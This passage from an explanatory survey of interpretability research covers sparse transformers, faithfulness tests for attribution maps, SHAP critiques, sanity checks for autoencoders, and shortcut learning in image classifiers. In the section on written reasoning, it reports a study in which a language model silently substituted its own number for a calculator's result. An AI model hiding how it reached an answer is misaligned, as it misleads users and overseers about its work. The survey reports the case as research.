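| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 76.39% |

The prototypes did not stop the networks from learning the shortcut, and compression is hard to notice in a picture of a bird's head.

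### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate the attention steps and layers of neurons described in the previous section. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make such a network understandable throughout. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

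Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained the models to continue Python code. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same overall loss.

In one task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model would be expected to write only one, which is wrong. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the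 circuit and then found it in both the complete model and dense models of similar ability. Their account covered only a small part of the network, so this is good evidence that partial explanations can be useful.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could reduce this, but graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They have also trained sparse models to mirror existing dense ones. This would avoid the extra computation of using a sparse model in practice, but the sparse model would then be an imitation of a black box, which Rudin objects to.

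Few of the nonzero weights have a simple meaning on their own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. In one of Gao's models, 37% of the nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the rules, and 35% passed on new text. Only 15% met a stricter standard, a reliably high average score over ten further samples of text. In two dense models, 1.5% and 0.4% of weights met the stricter standard.

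Isolating a circuit can also create a behaviour that the model never had. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, then searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while choosing between "he" and "she" took around 10. Drori set the removed parts to zero, which may be less faithful than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori criticises the search method rather than sparse training, but the result means that a circuit from a sparse model still needs testing, like any other post hoc explanation.

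### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

The evidence for Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict is strongest for tables of measurements, such as medical records or loan applications. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables and found no strict trade-off.

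A larger and more recent comparison is less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that rates methods on 51 tables with Elo scores, as in chess. A method rated d points above another should beat it on a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the tables. These results for tuned versions of three older methods and the top-rated newcomer come from *TabAbax* (2026), a November technical report that rates 99 methods:

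| Method | Elo | Comparisons won | How far the best method's error is below its own, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 19% | 33.8% |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 45% | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 1,411 | 62% | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 95% | 4.4% |

LightGBM should beat EBM, the additive model, on about 71% of tables, but usually not by much. On a table where the best method has an error of 0.100, the averages in the last column correspond to errors of about 0.121 for LightGBM and 0.126 for EBM. Boosted trees were among the strongest black-box models for tables when Rudin wrote, so her claim was roughly right for its time.

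Tabular foundation models, which train on many tables and then adapt to a new one, have changed this. On the same table, the figure for Kumo-Tabular would be about 0.105, and the model should beat EBM on 98% of tables. Researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in one pass. But GAMformer still predicts by adding separate curves, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where combinations of many inputs matter most.

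The answer for images depends on how much of the network has to be readable. Rudin and others wrote in their 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (not Molnar's textbook of the same name) that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks. The small gap on car pictures supports this if a readable last step is enough. Gao and colleagues required readable connections throughout a language network, and the gap was very large.

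People who understand a model can improve its data, an advantage that benchmarks also leave out and that Rudin considers more important. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The predictions improved significantly when the team interpreted the results and reprocessed the data, because they found errors in the dataset and false assumptions about its origin.

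### Does an understandable design overfit less?

An understandable design could reduce overfitting in two ways, and only one of them requires anybody to understand the model.

The restrictions that make a network understandable also leave it fewer ways to fit noise. Suppose a table has ten inputs, each divided into ten ranges. An additive model has about 100 numbers to learn, whereas a model with a separate answer for every combination has ten billion. With a few thousand examples, the additive model will overfit much less in the narrow sense, though it will underfit if combinations matter. This may be why additive models do comparatively well on small datasets. The benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the model's curves, and a soft preference for simplicity can also provide it in an unreadable network.

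Limiting the solutions a model can learn does not protect against shortcuts, because shortcuts are often simple. Suppose an additive model of the cat and dog pictures has two inputs: the colour of the corner, which matches the label 95% of the time, and the output of an animal detector, which is right 94% of the time. If their errors are independent, the most accurate additive model gives the colour a weight of ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94 and the detector a weight of ln(94/6) ≈ 2.75. When the two disagree, the model follows the colour. It is therefore wrong on 5% of the test pictures, but on half of the users' photographs, where the corner's colour is unrelated to the animal.

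Being able to read the model helps here, because a developer who sees the 2.94 can set it to zero without changing anything else, which lowers the error in use from 50% to 6%. The test error rises from 5% to 6%, so she has to know from something other than the test that the colour of a corner has nothing to do with cats.

She also has to be able to see the rule, which is easiest in an additive model with a few named inputs and smooth curves. In a concept model, the second decimal place of the "has whiskers" score could encode the colour, and in a prototype network, colour could contribute to the similarity between two patches. The grid project suggests that experts who can read a model find such problems, but it is a single case, described by one of the participants, and it had no comparison group of experts working with explanations of a black box.

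## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

A heat map that highlights the cat's face would be a plausible explanation of the patch network's answer, meaning that it agrees with what a person expects to see, but it would not be faithful to what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in 2020. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), they argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

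An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse. If a model relies only on the corner of an image, a map that highlights only that corner would look absurd but be correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of how it got there. Improving one property doesn't reliably improve the other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that explanations were not necessarily more faithful when they were more plausible or when the model was more resistant to shortcuts.

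Some common measures fail to separate the two. One that Sarpong and Commey list is how much of a heat map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the animal. For the patch network, the false map would get a high score and the true one a score near zero. The box helps to measure faithfulness only if the evaluator already knows that the network uses the animal.

A test of faithfulness needs a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, the explanation "the corner mattered" predicts that changing the corner will change the model's answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires such a prediction for any check, and adds that faithfulness comes in degrees. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies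 rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Removing the highest-scoring inputs

Evaluators most often test attribution scores by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. In the deletion test, they replace pixels with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and the model's confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so the confidence should rise quickly.

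For example, suppose we divide a cat picture into four regions, one containing the red patch, and the patch network gives "cat" a probability of 95% with the patch and 50% without it.

| Order of removal | Probability of "cat" after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch first | 95%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 59% |
| Patch last | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 50% | 86% |

A lower average is better, and random orders would average 72.5%. The map that highlights the corner passes, and a map that ranks the corner last does worse than chance.

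The weakness of this test is that it feeds the model pictures unlike any it was trained on. A network may misclassify a photograph with grey holes even if the holes cover nothing important. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures with the same kind of damage, accuracy was 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, and about 63 of the 76 points were lost because the first network had not been trained on such pictures.

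They therefore retrained the network after every removal, in a test known as ROAR (remove and retrain). They scored the pixels of every training and test picture, replaced the top-scoring share, trained five new networks on the altered pictures, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from random removal. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. SmoothGrad did even worse, but a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them did much better than random.

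Retraining also creates a problem, because the new networks may not use the same information as the old one. Suppose we remove the patches from the cat and dog pictures and retrain. The new network learns to recognise the animals and gets 94% right, compared with 95% before. The test would suggest that the patch hardly mattered, although the original network used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed. ROAR is better at showing which pixels carry information about the label than at showing which ones a particular network relied on.

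The shape of the holes can also reveal the correct class. If a method highlights the whole cat, removing those pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAD, a successor to ROAR that addresses this problem by filling the holes from the surrounding picture instead of retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone, since these partly reflect the structure of the data.

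Without retraining, the result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted features. For example, in the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. But the same small amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to x₁ as when added to x₂, so by that test x₁ looks more important. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, Integrated Gradients is among the best methods when the test uses zeros, while plain gradients are among the best when it uses added noise.

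They found the same instability in a standard image network, where the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed with the filling, so someone could favour a method by choosing the filling that suits it. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but methods earned 80% of their insertion score while the pictures were still highly unnatural. None of the existing fillings they tested removed information well without producing unnatural pictures, though one they designed for that specific network improved this trade-off.

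Even a high score is weak evidence of how the network produced its output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps directly for the insertion test and found that black inputs with no content could produce high confidence.

### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If an explanation stays the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers, it can't be describing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the layers either cumulatively or one at a time with the others left intact, and compared the resulting saliency map with the original. A second test compares the maps from a network trained on the true labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

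Plain gradients should change when the model's weights change. For f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). Guided backpropagation also computes gradients, but it discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps are crisp and attractive, but the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that Adebayo and colleagues found they hardly depended on the weights or the training data. A map can mislead by working like an edge detector. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that the outline of a cat looks like a good explanation of "cat" even if it has nothing to do with the decision.

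Other methods do much better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients maps before and after randomisation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

Failing the test is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, because the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures containing two objects and trained one network to name the first object and another to name the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and both maps differed visibly from those of a network with random weights. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their maps will look alike.

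Passing is also weak evidence, because a method can depend on the weights and still describe them badly. The two-object design is more informative because the experimenters know which object the network has to use, but it is harder to apply to a network that someone else has trained for a real task.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test, but a reader may not be able to tell from its scores what would happen if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the (average) output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each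 feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

With one feature, completeness alone causes the trouble. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and three functions:

| Function | From 0 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 1 | Attribution at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | x | x | 1 | 1 |
| g | 4x | 3 − 2x | 1 | −2 |
| h | 1 − x | x | 0 | 1 |

The function g rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and falls to 1 at x = 1. Both f and g rise by 1 overall, so any complete method gives both an attribution of 1. But if the lines continue past x = 1, a small increase in x from there raises f and lowers g. The function h starts and ends at 1, so its attribution is 0, although it behaves exactly like f around the input. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing a feature increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

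The general proof works the same way. We choose any behaviour for the model near the input, then change the function elsewhere until the score takes whatever value we like. The construction extends to models with many features because linearity lets us adjust one feature's score without involving the others.

To state the theorem, suppose somebody uses the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Let the sensitivity be the probability of saying "falls" when it falls, and the specificity the probability of saying "rises" when it rises, each for the least favourable model. Then for any decision rule that uses only the score,

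specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the model and says "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the possible models include functions that bend like g and h, which ReLU networks can easily represent, and that the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood the question is about. For linear models, the scores do reveal the behaviour. Plain gradients don't depend on a baseline, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they correctly answer questions about sufficiently small changes.

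This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might seldom produce functions like g, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by trying 20 nearby values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets. Each image question concerned the effect of a single pixel, which few people want to know, so the image result is less important.

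The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the output reacts to a feature, change the feature at random n times and look. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, there is a test that raises no false alarms and detects a reaction of size ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity above 90% would take about 20,000 queries.

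A guarantee that covers every possible function requires that growth. The developer of the patch network can avoid it by testing a specific change, such as recolouring the whole patch, which takes one query per picture. Direct questions like this work best for someone who already has a suspicion, whereas attribution maps are supposed to help people who don't.

### Rankings that change after retraining

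Many users care less about the exact scores than about which feature comes first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows each model's own scores, a stable one is the same for every model that training might produce, and a complete one decides the order of every pair of features. "Complete" in this sense has nothing to do with scores adding up.

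The proof takes four steps. Suppose training can produce one model in which income scores higher than debts and another in which debts score higher.

1. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say income above debts.
2. A stable ranking has to do so for both models.
3. A ranking faithful to the second model has to put debts above income.
4. These requirements contradict each other, and starting with debts above income leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

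Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof by computer. (They describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist. They do coexist, in SHAP for example. Bilodeau's theorem limits what anyone can infer from such scores.)

The important assumption is that both kinds of model occur, as they do in the Rashomon set of a dataset with two interchangeable features. Two features must be about equally important, as well as correlated, for chance to determine which one ranks higher. In a set of real loan records, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and the order of the two features never changed.

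Given that assumption, the contradiction follows almost immediately, since a fixed ranking can't match two models whose rankings differ. The theorem matters when someone treats one model's ranking as a fact about the world, or expects it to stay the same after retraining. It doesn't show that a ranking is wrong about the model it came from.

The problem's frequency is therefore more interesting than the proof. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the features by average SHAP score. They called a dataset unstable if, for any correlated pair of features, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The survey counted a swap anywhere in the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes it as a change in the "most important feature". Twenty features form 190 pairs, so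 one swap is an easy threshold to meet. The share of unstable datasets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

The survey included no neural networks, but a smaller experiment tested 20 small ones on medical records of breast tumours with 30 features. Across these networks, 87% of all pairs were unstable, compared with 37% for boosted trees. SHAP's own random sampling explains only a little of this, because 11% of pairs were unstable when the researchers explained one network 20 times with different samples. In a simulation of loan applications with several correlated kinds of income, such swaps meant that 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

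The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their scores. Features that are really interchangeable then come out roughly equal, and the honest report is a tie, so the ranking is no longer complete. For other pairs, keeping the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models, where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ measures how much that difference varies from model to model.

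Averaging over 25 models reduced swaps to below 1% in one test on artificial data and from 16–19% to 3–4% in another. In the tumour data, the most unstable pair still swapped 30% of the time. Its Δ was about 0.15σ, so it needs about 120 models according to the formula. Caraker and colleagues report no swaps with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average presumably contained the same 50.

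Averaging also shifts the explanation to what models of this kind usually rely on, rather than on one particular model. A developer who wants to know whether the network she is about to release relies on the patch needs an explanation of that network, even if the next network would be different.

### The case from formal logic

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, object to SHAP scores even for a single model with uncorrelated inputs. In one of their examples, x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common:

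| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

We want to explain why the output is 1 at the input (1, 1). The value x₁ = 1 is sufficient, because the output is then 1 whatever x₂ is.

SHAP compares average outputs. The average is 0.75 if we know neither input, 1 if we know only that x₁ is 1, 1.25 if we know only that x₂ is 1, and 1 if we know both. Learning x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its score, the average of the two changes, is 0. Learning x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to x₂, which makes no difference here, even though x₁ determines the output.

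Létoffé and colleagues have built similar examples with continuous functions, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps. They conclude that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

That goes further than the examples justify. SHAP correctly divides the 0.25 by which this output exceeds the average, and the two effects of x₁ do cancel. The mistake is to read a score of 0 as "unimportant". Many users do, and the examples show that this can badly mislead them, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

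The proposed correction keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value of a group of features to 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For complicated models, nobody can check such a guarantee for all possible inputs in reasonable time, so the tool nuSHAP checks it only on a sample. A feature can then look sufficient because the sample contains no counterexample. The rule also assigns 0 to a group that determines the output in 99% of cases.

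On real datasets, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features from the two tools with a measure that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same order). The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.0 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The tools measure different things, so the comparison can't establish which is right, but users of the digit network would get a different explanation from each.

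### When the explanation tool overfits

Explanation methods that involve training can overfit. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so it can almost always fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,000 examples, including random ones. Its accuracy on those examples is therefore no evidence that the network represents anything. For example, the extra output layer in Becker and colleagues' work fitted most of the random labels on the training pictures.

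Testing the probe on new examples does not always expose this kind of overfitting, because the same words recur in text. Suppose a probe meant to test whether a layer represents grammatical number labels 97% of the words in new sentences correctly. It may only have memorised a list of words. As a control, we can give every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and train an identical probe on those labels. If that probe gets 92% right, memorised vocabulary could account for most of the original 97%. If it gets 55%, the layer probably represents number in a form that a linear probe can use.

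Sparse autoencoders need similar controls. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then judged which marked words in a text fit that description. For the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, though the difference was clearer in small models.

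A random network can yield readable features because the text it processes already has structure. Each occurrence of "serendipitous" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random weights turn it into a fairly consistent pattern of activations. The autoencoder finds this pattern, so "fires on the word serendipitous" correctly describes the feature. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random list instead, the scores fell almost to chance.

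So the descriptions can be faithful, but they don't show that the network learned anything. The trained model did differ from the random copies on one measure. Its features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while those in the random copies mostly still responded to only one or a few.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, did the same to the patterns that activate its entries, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

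| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions did learn something, since training still adjusted their other parts. Where limited movement was allowed, a direction could turn by about 37 degrees, enough to capture much of a real feature. But if high scores on these measures proved that an autoencoder had found the model's own features, the restricted versions should have scored much further below the unrestricted ones.

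Results were worse in an experiment where the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. This is a concern for a developer looking for an unexpected shortcut, because the feature she needs may well be rare.

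Another useful check is to retrain the tool. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, two autoencoders with 131,000 dictionary entries each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They recommend treating the features an autoencoder finds as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model really uses.

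### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text reads like an explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful if its steps capture the model's internal decision process. Some researchers also use "faithfulness" for a different property, agreement with the documents a user has supplied.

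The usual test is to change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and its explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high. An experimenter lowers the debts, and the model still rejects the application. She then restores the debts and changes only the postcode, which the explanation never mentioned. The model now approves the application, so the explanation was at best incomplete.

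The result of lowering the debts would not by itself show whether they were a reason for the rejection. If the income was also too low, the model would still reject the application, even if the debts had been a real reason. Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the experimenter can only change things she has thought of.

In an experiment from October 2026, *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* applies this idea to dementia forecasts. An attribution method scores the evidence, and a language model turns the scores into prose. The evaluation splits the prose into single claims and checks each one, including claims about how valuable a missing test result would be. It builds on work by Javadov and colleagues, who asked a model how much it depended on one kind of input, such as a picture, and then removed or restored that input. Because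 the forecast and the prose are produced separately, the scores can misrepresent the forecasting model and the text can misrepresent the scores.

Reading a model's activations can reveal what its text leaves out. In a study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this showed that a model had replaced a rigged calculator's result with its own without saying so. Nothing the model wrote was false, but a user who saw only the answer would have assumed that the number came from the calculator.

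Readers have trouble noticing such gaps by themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

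## Can explanations reveal overfitting?

A test set already reveals overfitting of the narrow kind, so an explanation adds little. At most, a developer might want a list of the training examples the network has memorised, which a heat map can't provide.

Explanations could add much more by exposing shortcuts, which a test set from the same collection doesn't reveal. The best-known evidence for this comes from photographs of horses and from chest X-rays.

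### A photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small areas of a picture statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two models recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the classifier. Average precision here measures how well a model ranks horse pictures ahead of the rest.

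The heat maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the horse and its rider for the network but the bottom left corner of the image for the classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag in that corner. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from one of them, the classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. The edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps, because they test the model directly. Researchers now call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

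### Marks on chest X-rays

In 2020 many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Most groups had taken the X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Their networks did well on new images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on a second dataset, with all its images from one Spanish region, also did worse on images from the first.

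Heat maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the edges of the image and the letters marking a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. To check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

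The drop in performance on outside data had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped to identify the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either dataset, which would help them in both if infection were more common in one sex. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the half that remained on outside data came from shortcuts of this kind.

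The explanation method also affects what an inspector sees. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations.

### From single pictures to whole datasets

Someone who looks at 20 heat maps may miss a shortcut that affects one picture in 100. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, heat maps of individual predictions can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heat maps into groups:

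1. Compute a heat map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Measure how similar each map is to the others, and calculate from these similarities a list of numbers called eigenvalues.
4. Look for a jump in the list. The number of values before the jump suggests how many distinct groups there are.
5. Have a person look at a few maps from each group.

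Suppose four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between pairs. In the simplest version of the method, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. Two small values come before the jump to 2.1, so there are two groups.

For the horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. It also found that the neural network used the plain blue padding around many aeroplanes as a cue. The researchers had added this padding to make the pictures square, by repeating the pixels at the border, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. They had missed this shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automates more of the search by scoring how cleanly the groups separate, so a person can start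 with the most suspicious classes.

SpRAy groups heat maps by where the important pixels are, not by what they depict. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that a watermark in varying positions would end up in several groups. The tag's split into separate groups for upright and wide pictures looks like a mild case of this. Their method uses a second model to divide each picture into named segments, such as "eyes" or "mane". It then averages the heat map over each segment, ranks the segments within the picture, and pools the results across pictures.

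Hinns and Martens tested the method on networks trained to tell horses from zebras, after adding watermarks in random corners to a varying share of the zebra training pictures. They then used it to explain all the networks on the same test pictures, every one of which had a watermark. The watermark stood out in the pooled ranking once about 15% of the zebra training pictures had one. Accuracy barely differed between clean and watermarked test pictures until the share passed 25%, and the difference reached 50 percentage points when every zebra training picture had a watermark. The method therefore revealed the shortcut at a lower share than accuracy did, but Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" in the list of 12 segments to look for. The ranking would not have shown watermarks to a developer who hadn't thought to list them.

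OSCAR, from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, looks for shortcuts that people can't see, such as traces of a patient's sex in a brain scan. It compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. For each network, OSCAR divides every picture into the same regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the pictures. If the tested network uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network more than the task alone would explain. The measure is the partial correlation

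(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]

where r_TA is the correlation between the rankings of the tested and attribute networks, and B stands for the balanced network. If r_TB and r_AB are both 0.5, an r_TA of 0.25 gives a partial correlation of 0, because the balanced network accounts for all of the similarity. An r_TA of 0.8 gives 0.73.

In one experiment, networks had to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. The biased network was trained on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. With one common type of network, the partial correlation was about 0.96, and it fell below zero as the researchers added more counterexamples. A probe would not have revealed this difference, because it could predict a person's sex almost as well from the balanced network as from the biased one, although only the biased one relied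 heavily on that information.

OSCAR requires aligned images, and someone has to name the attribute and label it. Anyone with those labels could also just compare the error rates of the four groups. On blond hair, the biased network's accuracy was only about 21% for its worst group. But OSCAR also shows where in the image the cue lies, which error rates can't do.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

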